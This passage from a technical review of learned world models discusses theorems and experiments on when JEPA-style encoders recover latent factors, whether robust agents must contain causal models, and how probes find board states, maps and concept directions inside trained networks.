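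Suppose $\rho = 0.9$ and the embedding is a single number. A linear feature has correlation 0.9 and loss $2 - 1.8 = 0.2$. If 20% of the feature's variance is quadratic instead, the correlation is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.882$ and the loss is 0.236. The excess loss is $\delta = 0.036$.

A second theorem turns such an excess into a limit on the encoder's error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance of the embedding's covariance matrix from the identity. For some orthogonal $Q$,

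$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h(z) - Qz \rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)} .$$

In the example, $\varepsilon = 0$ and $D = 0.036/0.18 = 0.2$, so the error is at most 0.24. The actual error is $(1-\sqrt{0.8})^2 + 0.2$, or about 0.21, so the bound is fairly tight. It loosens when the paired frames are nearly identical. With $\rho = 0.99$, the same 20% quadratic share would raise the loss by only 0.004, a difference that training noise could easily mask.

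Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero checked their proofs in Lean 4, a program that verifies each logical step, but they took several standard results, including the $\rho^d$ rule, as axioms.

### Why the factors have to be Gaussian

The third theorem runs in the other direction. Within the class of worlds defined by independence, stationarity and additive noise, if every whitened minimiser of the loss has the form $h(z) = Qz$, then $z$ is Gaussian. For almost any distribution, the feature of a factor that correlates best across the pair rises or falls steadily with the factor. Linear recovery needs more, namely that this feature be a straight line $az + b$. That forces the factor's density $p$ to satisfy

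$$K\,(\log p)'(z) = -\lambda\left(z + \frac{b}{a}\right),$$

where $K$ is the strength of the noise and $\lambda$ the speed at which the feature changes. If the slope of $\log p$ is a straight line, $\log p$ is a parabola and $p$ is a bell curve. This reverses a classical result. When factors mix linearly, Gaussian factors are the one kind that independence alone cannot separate.

With SIGReg, the conflict arises when a factor is not Gaussian. If the block's position is uniform across the table, for example, an encoder that outputs the position faithfully has a uniform output, which SIGReg penalises. To satisfy SIGReg, the encoder has to stretch the two ends of the table until the output looks like a bell curve. The damage can be modest, since a linear probe on that stretched output would still explain $3/\pi$, or about 95%, of the variance in position. In tests that varied the shape of the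 factors' distribution, linear recovery was best when the factors were Gaussian for SIGReg, VICReg and InfoNCE, but SIGReg and InfoNCE continued to work over a wider range of heavy-tailed distributions than VICReg did.

Gaussian factors are also not sufficient on their own. For example, a factor could flip its sign whenever it lies within 1 of zero and otherwise keep its value. It would stay Gaussian, but the $\rho^d$ rule would no longer apply to it. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero acknowledge such cases but reply that continuous random drift does not produce these jumps over a short interval.

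A more ordinary problem is that factors change at different speeds. Suppose the correlation between frames is 0.99 for the lamp's brightness and 0.95 for the block's position. The centred square of brightness then has a correlation of $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$, which is higher than the block's. The same is true of the polynomials of degree three, four and five, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$. With whitening as the only constraint, an encoder with five outputs would reach its lowest loss by using all five to encode the lamp's brightness. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero derive the general condition for avoiding this, which is that the fastest factor changes at most twice as fast as the slowest. In their runs with unequal speeds, the encoder did record the square of a slow factor in place of a fast one. The slow-feature objection therefore also applies within the theory meant to show when JEPAs succeed.

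### The rotation that remains

Even under ideal conditions the embedding is $Qz$, so each of its numbers can be a mixture of block position, brightness and everything else. A linear probe can still read out any factor exactly. A planner may not need the probe at all, according to the fourth theorem. Let $\ell(z, a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ in state $z$ and $\ell_T(z)$ the cost of the final state. If neither changes under rotation,

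$$\ell(Rz, a) = \ell(z, a), \qquad \ell_T(Rz) = \ell_T(z) \quad \text{for every orthogonal } R,$$

then planning in the embedding space gives the same best plan, at the same cost, as planning with the true factors. Distance to a goal qualifies when the state and the goal rotate together, because $\lVert Qz - Qz^* \rVert = \lVert z - z^* \rVert$.

Many useful cost functions do not qualify. The goal image for the block also shows the arm, so plain distance penalizes a misplaced arm as well as a misplaced block. To count only the block, the designer has to know which directions in the embedding space represent it, which requires some labelled frames or another source of information.

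Recovering the factors also does not provide the invariance that robust decisions need. If brightness is one of the factors, a perfect encoder records it, so dimming the lamp changes the embedding. A decision is invariant to brightness only if its readout gives no weight to the brightness direction. The theorem shows that such a readout exists and is linear.

Zheng and colleagues try to remove the rotation. Their example is a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a knife. If one number in the embedding mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. No test of the embedding's distribution can detect this mixing, because a round Gaussian looks the same after any rotation. Their method, DSReg, therefore uses the links between the embedding's numbers and the observed pixels. In the 1,000-pixel frame where a lamp changes 990 pixels and a ball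 changes the other 10, an embedding with one number for each factor has $990 + 10 = 1{,}000$ links. After a 45-degree rotation, each number affects every pixel, which makes 2,000 links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links, using a smooth approximation to the count.

Their theorem says that the sparsest rotation recovers each factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables and the effects do not cancel by coincidence. One set may contain another, so the theorem allows for a lamp that lights the whole scene. With raw pixels, though, the condition is harder to meet than it sounds. For example, if a block can slide anywhere on the table, moving it sideways or forwards affects the same set of pixels over its full range, so counting the links between factors and pixels cannot separate the two directions. DSReg did match a rotation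 fitted with the true labels on encoders trained from rendered images, but Zheng and colleagues have tested it only on simulated or rendered data.

### Recovery in simulation

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero first tested the theory on data where they controlled every factor. They measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of the factors' variance that a linear readout explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In one two-factor test, the process $g$ was the twist described above, and the trained encoder undid it. Only alignment could have caused this, because the observations were already Gaussian before training and SIGReg had nothing to correct.

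They then raised the number of factors from 2 to 4,096, scrambling them with a fixed nonlinear network. A linear readout of the scrambled observations gave an $R^2$ between about 0.73 and 0.78. A linear readout of the outputs of encoders trained with SIGReg or VICReg stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 factors. With SIGReg, it fell to 0.66 at 4,096 factors, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 raised it to 0.9994. These encoders were built to invert the scrambling, which removes one of the main difficulties of real images. A general-purpose network reached about 0.99 with eight factors.

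Recovery also depended on the balance between the two parts of the loss. When SIGReg had half the total weight, the embedding was Gaussian but carried no information about the factors. At a weight of 0.05, LeJEPA's suggested default, recovery was best for moderate $\rho$ and worse at 0.99, where the pairs are nearly identical and the alignment loss is too small relative to SIGReg. At weights of 0.01 or less, recovery kept improving as $\rho$ rose, as long as the weight was large enough for the constraint to work.

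Nobody knows the true number of factors in a real scene, so the experiments also varied the size of the embedding. With eight true factors and a four-dimensional embedding, recovery was 0.49, because the encoder kept a four-dimensional part of the factors intact and dropped the rest. The paper leaves open which part the encoder keeps. When all factors drift at the same speed, the loss does not favor factors that describe the block over those that describe the lamp.

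### How the data were collected

The most instructive test used Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist. The two joint angles determine the whole image, and the encoder had to compress each 64-by-64-pixel image into two numbers. The experimenters rendered the images the same way in two conditions. In one, they drew the angles from a bell curve and let them drift as the theory assumes. In the other, they took pairs of angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards goals.

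| Training pairs | Embedding predicted from the angles | Shoulder read from the embedding | Wrist read from the embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian drift, $\rho = 0.95$ | 0.95 | 0.95 (both joints together) | 0.95 (both joints together) |
| Policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

All entries are $R^2$ values, and a negative value means the prediction is worse than guessing the average. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero emphasise that recovery from the policy's data never exceeds 0.5. This score measures how well a linear function of the angles predicts the embedding. When a linear probe instead predicted the angles from the embedding, the best setting reached about 0.8 for each joint. The policy-trained encoder had therefore captured much of the arm's position, but in a warped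 form.

The policy's data had several problems at once, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian factors. The policy favoured two wrist positions, and the joints changed at different speeds. In 13.6% of samples the shoulder had turned more than half a revolution from zero, so a still image couldn't show which turn it was on. The evaluation images were also Gaussian samples in every condition, so the policy-trained encoders faced a distribution shift that the others did not.

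The spacing of the frames made a large difference. Adjacent frames had correlations of 0.999 or more, which left almost no signal for alignment, and the encoder failed to capture the wrist at all. Gaps of 8 or 16 frames worked best. At those gaps, the changes in the angles were close to Gaussian, while the correlations were still between about 0.96 and 0.99.

In a small planning test with the same encoders, the experimenters drew a straight line in the embedding space between a start and a goal, looked up the nearest stored frame for each point on it, and measured the length of the resulting path in joint angles. Over 30 pairs, the Gaussian encoder's path lengths were statistically indistinguishable from those of a planner that knew the angles, while the policy-trained encoder gave longer paths. No arm had to follow these paths, so the test evaluates the geometry of the embedding but not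 control.

They advise collecting training data by exploration that resembles a random walk with equal spread in all directions. This is feasible for a free-moving arm but harder with a block on the table, because an arm that wanders at random seldom touches the block, and most of the video would show it at rest. A robot has the least control over the distribution of the factors it can't change directly.

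### Natural photographs

Photographs come without a list of true factors, so Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero tested whether linear probes can detect properties that people have annotated, as the theory implies. They used ImageNet-X labels for 17 properties, such as pose, pattern and background, on 43,603 photographs. The table gives the mean accuracy over the nine properties that had enough examples for a meaningful comparison. Chance is 0.5.

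| Encoder | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| LeJEPA | 0.677 |
| iBOT, same training images | 0.628 |
| DINO, same training images | 0.589 |
| DINOv2, far more images | 0.656 |
| DINOv3, far more images | 0.645 |
| Untrained network | 0.545 |
| Raw pixels | 0.533 |

LeJEPA came first on eight of the nine properties, but the absolute figures are low, at 0.616 for colour and 0.594 for background. The comparison may also favour LeJEPA. Each probe received 64 numbers, which for LeJEPA were the output its loss is applied to, and for the other models were the 64 strongest components of a 768-number embedding. According to the appendix, this reduction discards proportionally more from DINO and iBOT. The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because LeJEPA could be a better encoder for many other reasons.

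### Where real scenes leave the theory

The table violates the independence assumption most clearly. The block moves only when the arm touches it, so its next position depends on the arm as well as on its current position. Dependence does little harm if the factors are correlated but jointly Gaussian and drift together at the same speed. A change of coordinates then makes them independent, and the encoder recovers them up to a linear map that distorts distances. Contact creates a dependence that this change of coordinates doesn't remove, and a world model of the table has to learn it. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero list dependent factors as an open question.

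They give three reasons for assuming Gaussian factors: the Gaussian assumes least for a given mean and variance, nobody can establish the true distribution from observations alone, and quantities relevant to a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a bell curve. They call these arguments rather than evidence. The argument from sums suits the brightness of a cloudy sky better than the angle of a wrist with mechanical stops, or a lamp that is either on or off. They add that their approximate theorem does not need these arguments, but although it allows for imperfect alignment and whitening, its proof relies on Gaussian factors throughout. Their experiment with other distributions, in which recovery declined gradually for SIGReg, is a better response to doubts about the assumption.

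The theorems also describe the best possible encoder given unlimited data, and don't show whether training will find it. At 4,096 factors, for example, the theory still applied, but recovery failed because the batch was too small. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero acknowledge this limitation. In their runs, recovery improved slowly at first and then jumped to its final value within a few hundred steps, which the theory does not explain.

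The guarantee also requires the process $g$ to stay the same. It covers the lamp's whole brightness range if brightness varied during training, but it does not cover a repainted table if the table was brown in every training frame.

Finally, the result covers states but not the effects of actions, so an encoder could meet every condition of the theorem and the model could still be wrong about what happens when the arm pushes the block. In simulation, adding a predictor without actions to the objective left recovery almost unchanged, at 0.987 for a linear predictor and 0.988 for a nonlinear one, against 0.989 without a predictor. Recovery is unproven for the nonlinear predictor, since a flexible enough predictor could compensate for a distorted embedding. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero reply that a rotated state at least makes the effects of actions no harder to learn, because effects that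 are linear in the true factors remain linear in the embedding. They expect a proof for actions to require that the actions explore every direction of the latent space. They also suggest that training the network to infer the action, as AVL-JEPA does, might remove the need for Gaussian factors.

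## Whether good prediction implies a model of causes

Even if the encoder recovers every latent factor of the table scene and the predictor forecasts each new frame well, the model can still be wrong about which factors depend on which. It may represent that the arm and the block move together, but not whether the arm pushes the block or the block drags the arm. This does no harm while the scene stays as it was in training, but it matters when someone changes one part of the scene and the model has to predict what else will change.

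### What watching leaves open

Imagine two lamps over the table and a long video of them. Both lamps are on in 54% of frames, both are off in 34%, and each is on alone in 6%. Each lamp is therefore on 60% of the time, and when lamp A is on, lamp B is on in 90% of frames. Perhaps A switches B through an unreliable wire. Perhaps B switches A, or a hidden timer controls both. All three arrangements can produce exactly these percentages, because the same joint distribution splits either way:

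$$P(A,B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B).$$

A network that predicts the lamps from such frames reaches the same loss whichever wiring is real. The order of events helps a little in identifying the wiring. If A always changes one frame before B, B isn't switching A, but a timer that switches both lamps with different delays would produce the same frames as a wire from A to B.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, whatever normally controls it. Here, someone forces a lamp on by hand.

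| Wiring | B is on when A happens to be on | B is on after someone forces A on | A is on after someone forces B on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A switches B | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| B switches A | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| A timer switches both | 90% | 60% | 60% |

A causal model consists of a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and a rule for each variable that gives its probability once its direct causes are known. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) links such models to robustness through the principle that an intervention on some variables replaces their rules and leaves the others unchanged. If someone takes over lamp A, a system with a model of the wiring has to revise only the rule for lamp A. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gave its name to the research programme based on this principle, which tries to learn embeddings that capture causal structure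 so that the unchanged rules carry over to new conditions. According to the survey, learning a complete causal model is difficult without extensive supervision or knowledge of the domain.

A robot arm's actions change the scene, so its training data contain interventions, but only on things the arm can reach. If the policy that chose the actions was reacting to the scene, the actions also correlate with things they don't affect. For example, if an arm pushes only under a bright lamp, pushing and brightness coincide in the data. Maes and colleagues add that contacts, occlusions and changed physical parameters may be missing from the data.

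### From robust decisions to a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assumed a system that already decides well under many changes and asked what it must know. Their "causal world model" is a graph with probabilities, as described above, rather than an encoder and a predictor.

In this setting, a decision-maker, who may see part of the environment, makes one choice and receives a score that depends on that choice and on some of the environment's variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as forcing a lamp on or moving an object by five centimetres. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. The decision-maker knows which change has occurred.

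The theorem assumes that the choice does not affect the variables that determine the score, as with a bet or a diagnosis, and that no single way of choosing is best in every environment. For almost all tasks that meet these assumptions, the best choices under every mixture of local interventions determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence the score. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes only the spread of the score and never its average.

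The proof extracts probabilities from the points at which the best choice changes. Suppose a program bets on whether lamp B is on, without seeing either lamp, and wins one point if it is right. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that B is on after someone forces A on. Now tell the program that, with probability $q$, someone will force A on and leave B alone, and that otherwise someone will force A on and B off. A bet on "on" wins with probability $qp$, and a bet on "off" wins with probability $1-qp$. The best bet changes where the two are equal:

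$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{2p}.$$

If the program switches from "off" to "on" at $q = 0.56$, then $p$ is about 0.9, while a switch at 0.83 means $p$ is about 0.6. A similar test with A forced off gives a second probability, and if the two differ, A influences B. An observer can thus work out the wiring from the bets, without watching the lamps or looking inside the program. With more variables, the proof works backwards from the score along each causal path.

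Real systems don't always choose perfectly. Richens and Everitt show that when a system's expected score is within $\delta$ of the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows linearly with $\delta$ for small $\delta$. Some weak causal links may then be impossible to detect.

The theorem therefore shows that robustness implies a causal model, not that accurate prediction implies robustness. A network that has only learned to predict the two lamps from video does not meet its conditions. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good choices under these changes, but prediction alone may not provide such a model. In their example, a classifier with enough data to learn exactly how features and labels occur together still can't in general tell which causes which, and it needs to know this to adapt to shifts in both.

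The theorem also requires the system to decide well under every mixture of interventions on every environmental variable, including those it can't observe, and no finite set of tests can establish that it does. Richens and Everitt expect that a system robust to fewer changes needs less causal knowledge. An encoder that ignores the table's colour because it trained on many colours may therefore contain very little of a causal model. The theorem doesn't cover tasks such as pushing a block, where the action changes the scene that determines the score. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks but have not proved it.

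How much "learned" means here is also debatable. A lookup table with the best decision for every possible change would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could work out the causal structure from its entries. So even a perfectly robust system need not have an embedding in which a probe can find the causes.

### From general goals to a predictive model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act repeatedly. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume the environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent. They also assume the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

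The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. Let $n$ be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and suppose that the agent achieves every such goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, and the two differ by at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{P\,(1-P)}{1-\delta}\right)^{1/2} .$$

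This proof also relies on a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a certain push lands the block on a mark with unknown probability $P$. The agent must make the push 100 times from the same starting state, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either at most $r$ landings or more than $r$. A capable agent chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is small and "at most $r$" when $r$ is large. It switches near the median number of landings, so a switch at $r = 70$ implies that $P$ is about 0.7.

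For $P = 0.7$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula limits the error to about 0.07. With $\delta = 0.9$, which allows an agent that fails most of the time, the limit is still about 0.2, and longer goals reduce it. For a rare event with $P = 0.01$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not represent the event at all.

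The result also fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. An agent can choose the action most likely to reach a state in one step without knowing how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

They tested the recovery of a model in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from randomly chosen actions, and each failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests that recovery may work even when the theorem's condition isn't met, though an environment with 20 visible states is much simpler than one observed through 120,000 pixel values.

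The assumption that the agent sees the whole state is a serious restriction, because a camera on the table doesn't show mass or friction. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed environments and to less general agents. A remaining limit, which Richens and colleagues stress, is that their proof shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a model but not that the agent plans with it.

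An agent can also know all the transition probabilities without knowing the causes. If both lamps change within one time step, the transition probabilities can be the same whether A switches B or B switches A. The agent can then plan for any goal without knowing which lamp switches the other, as long as no one takes control of either lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent's success on many tasks in one environment is therefore weak evidence that it will be robust in another.

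### Board states in an Othello network

Neither theorem covers a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. Researchers have instead examined such networks in small worlds where the right answer is known, such as Othello, a board game in which a new disc flips some of the opponent's discs.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a variant of GPT, the kind of network used in many language models, to predict legal Othello moves from earlier moves. The network was given no board, but it learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. The researchers then trained probes to read the positions of the discs from the network's activations, the internal numbers that serve as its embedding. Nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones.

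A probe might be able to read the board from the network's activations even if the network doesn't use the board to make its predictions. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. In certain situations they did. Richens and Everitt point out that this worked even for boards outside the training distribution, which suggests that the network used the board state much as a causal model would.

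*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why linear probes had done worse. The network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc changes from "mine" to "yours" when the turn passes, so a fixed linear formula for "black" would have to reverse its sign every turn, while a formula for "mine" would not. With these labels, simple vector arithmetic on the activations was enough to control the network's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer network. Such a shallow network may not have computed much beyond its input, so the editing experiments are stronger evidence than the probes.

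The training games also affected what the network learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compares a network trained on synthetic games with one trained on championship games, after replacing some of each network's moves with other legal ones. The network trained on synthetic games still produced nearly perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Strong players avoid most legal positions, so a network can predict their moves without learning to track the board in positions they never reach. The Reacher arm's encoder had a similar weakness when it was trained on a policy's data rather than on data from wide exploration.

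### Taxi routes and forced detours

The same paper tests networks trained on routes between an origin and a destination in a city. Two routes that reach the same junction with the same destination can continue in the same ways, so a network that tracks position should allow the same continuations after both. A network trained on random walks scored 100% on this test when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it included continuations long enough to reveal any difference between positions. Many junctions allow the same turns, so a network can predict a legal next turn without tracking its exact position.

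A detour test replaces the network's preferred turn with another legal one, much as a closed street forces a driver off the expected route. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a severe version of this test. At each junction before the destination, the program had a 0.75 probability of forcing the turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability, provided the destination could still be reached. Of 10,000 rides, 63.6% ended at the destination, 25.6% included an illegal move and 10.7% stopped elsewhere.

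The paper traces part of the failure to the network's internal code for position. Single forced turns did not immediately disrupt this code. Repeated forced turns produced long, improbable rides far from the destination, during which the network updated the code only weakly. The rides recovered when the researchers edited the code. This network therefore had something like a map and depended on it, but it could lose track of its position on rides unlike those in its training data.

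A network may also have trouble adding to its map. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained networks on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks saw only the cities' code numbers and the answers, yet for most kinds of question a linear probe could read the cities' coordinates from the activations. Park then took networks trained on all seven kinds and continued training them with questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Training on some kinds of question hindered the networks from placing the new cities on the existing map and made their answers to other questions worse.

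### Orbits with and without a force law

Planetary motion is a harder case because it has two good descriptions. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse, which predicts where a planet will be. Newton explained the ellipse by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun, and his law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't address.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately even in systems it had not seen. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, using what they call an inductive bias probe. For them, a world model is a rule $\phi$ that assigns every input $x$ to a state. The probe trains the network further on many small data sets whose answers depend only on the state, and then examines the network's answers $m(x)$ to new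 inputs. When there are finitely many states and two possible answers, it measures

$$R = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad D = P\big(m(x) \ne m(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big).$$

In Othello, for instance, the experimenters label every board 0 or 1 at random, and a network should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board. A network that always answers 0 has a perfect $R$ but a $D$ of zero, so both measures are necessary. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves rather than by disc positions. Ordinary probes can miss this because they detect information that the network contains but may not use when it learns something new.

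The network trained on orbits had a weak bias towards Newton's mechanics. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the force on each planet, it predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas to fit data derived a nonsensical law of gravity from these predictions, and the law changed with the sample of data. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal rules that worked for its original task.

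Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the network's design had made Newton's law hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random vector at the start of training, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the trained vectors, it recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a network can't compute $1/r^2$ reliably from inaccurate distances.

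Liu and colleagues gave their own network the raw coordinates instead. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and with the right amount of noise it predicted better than the version with bins at every data set size they tried. The law it learned then depended on how many past positions it was given.

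| Past positions available | Forces read from the network ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse read from the network ($R^2$) | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

Newton's law makes two positions enough if the time step $\Delta t$ is short. With $G$ for the gravitational constant and $M$ for the sun's mass, the next position is approximately

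$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3} .$$

The last term is the effect of the force, and the rest is arithmetic on the two known positions. A network that sees only those two positions has to compute something very close to the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also averages out noise.

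The network that predicted better thus had the less accurate representation of the force, which counts directly against the idea that lower prediction error brings a model closer to the causes. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with conditions far outside its training data. This is plausible because, if the sun's mass doubled, the force rule could be corrected by changing one constant, while an ellipse fitted to the old orbit would be wrong.

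It is less clear whether the remedy would work where nobody knows the law. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because Newton's equation needs exactly two, although they describe their built-in biases as simple and general. A window that short could hide the mass of the block on the table. They also knew to probe for forces and ellipses, and they acknowledge that a linear probe can find only what the researcher already knows to look for.

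### Surprise at impossible events

For ordinary video, researchers seldom have a formula to look for, so they test whether a model distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. The method comes from developmental psychology, where infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The experimenter prepares two clips that differ in only one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both clips but comes out in only one.

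A model trained by latent prediction can take this test without a decoder. It encodes the frames so far, predicts the embedding of the frames to come, and compares this with their actual embedding:

$$S_t = \left\lVert P\big(E(o_{\le t})\big) - E(o_{>t}) \right\rVert .$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ denotes the frames up to time $t$, and $o_{>t}$ denotes the frames after it. The predictor receives no action. The distance $S_t$ is the model's surprise, and the model passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible clip, which guessing would get right half the time.

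*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applies this test to V-JEPA, a JEPA for video, without further training its encoder or predictor. V-JEPA had not trained on any of the test videos. The paper concludes that an understanding of intuitive physics, such as knowing that hidden objects continue to exist, can develop from predicting ordinary video. If the two clips differ in only one event, success shows that the embedding carries information about the ball, because the model could not detect the ball's absence if the encoder had discarded that information.

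Success does not show that the model has learned why the ball should reappear. Objects that pass behind a screen in ordinary video usually come out again, and a predictor can learn this regularity from such video. Its surprise may also reflect simpler visual differences between the clips. Psychologists face the same problem with infants and reduce it by first showing the infants similar scenes until the scenes are familiar.

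*IntPhys 2* (2025) makes the test harder than its predecessor, IntPhys, which used very basic scenes. The new clips have realistic textures, complex lighting, moving shadows and objects that hide one another. Some also use a moving camera, so the place where a hidden ball should reappear in the frame depends on the camera's motion as well as the ball's. A model therefore can't rely on a fixed position in the image.

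*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, questions whether video alone is enough to learn intuitive physics. One reason for doubt is that a light block and a heavy block look the same at rest on the table. A model that has only watched them at rest has no basis for predicting that the heavy block will slide less far when the arm pushes both equally hard.

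## How concepts are laid out in an embedding space

The third premise of the argument for robust embeddings is that concepts become simple shapes or directions in the embedding space. If an encoder put cups on the left of the table and cups on the right in unrelated parts of the space, a robot that had learned to recognise the first group would have to learn the second from scratch. Researchers describe a better arrangement in three ways: a concept may be a direction, a convex region around a typical example, or one of many features that share a smaller number of dimensions.

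### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to one direction in the embedding space, so moving in that direction adds the concept from any starting point. Most work on it concerns language models, because pairs of words that differ in one concept are easy to find. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "linear" and examines how they relate. The first is that the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". The second is that a linear probe can classify a text as English or French. The third is that adding a fixed vector to the embedding of "He is the" changes the likely next word from "king" to "queen".

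A two-dimensional example connects these meanings. A language model gives each text $x$ a vector $\lambda(x)$ and each possible next word $y$ a vector $\gamma(y)$, and their dot product sets the word's probability:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big).$$

Let the word vectors be (1, 0) for "man", (1, 1) for "woman", (3, 0) for "king" and (3, 1) for "queen". The step from the male word to the female one is (0, 1) in both pairs. If the text "He is the" has the vector (1, −2), "king" scores 3 and "queen" scores 1, which makes "king" $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "queen". The second coordinate of the text vector is the log-odds of the female word over the male one, so a probe for gender needs only that number. Adding (0, 4) to the text vector raises "queen" to 5 and leaves "king" at 3, which reverses the odds without changing the preference for royal words over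 common ones.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formal definition using counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept and agree in all others. Write $e(c)$ for the vector that belongs to a combination of concepts $c$. Concept $i$ is linearly encoded if a single unit vector $u$ satisfies

$$e(c_{i \to 1}) - e(c_{i \to 0}) = \alpha u, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

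for every setting of the other concepts, where the length $\alpha$ may vary. The hypothesis therefore makes a strong prediction about new cases, because the direction has to be the same even in combinations that training never included.

The angles between such directions depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. In the example, replacing each word vector $(a, b)$ by $(a+b, b)$ and each text vector $(p, q)$ by $(p, q-p)$ leaves every dot product, and so every probability, unchanged. But the gender step changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), while the step from "man" to "king" remains (2, 0), so the angle between them shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, which measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They use it to build probes and steering vectors from counterfactual pairs, and they report linear representations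 of concepts in the language model LLaMA-2. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, argues that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears even where it should not.

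The method also handles only two-valued concepts with single-token pairs such as "male" and "female", as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. Many natural concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, and *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to cover them. Images are even harder to pair, because a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 usually differ in style and stroke width too, as *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) observes. That paper pairs images whose embeddings are close and assumes that they differ only in the digit, which presupposes some of the structure in the embedding space that one would like to test.

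### Concepts as convex regions

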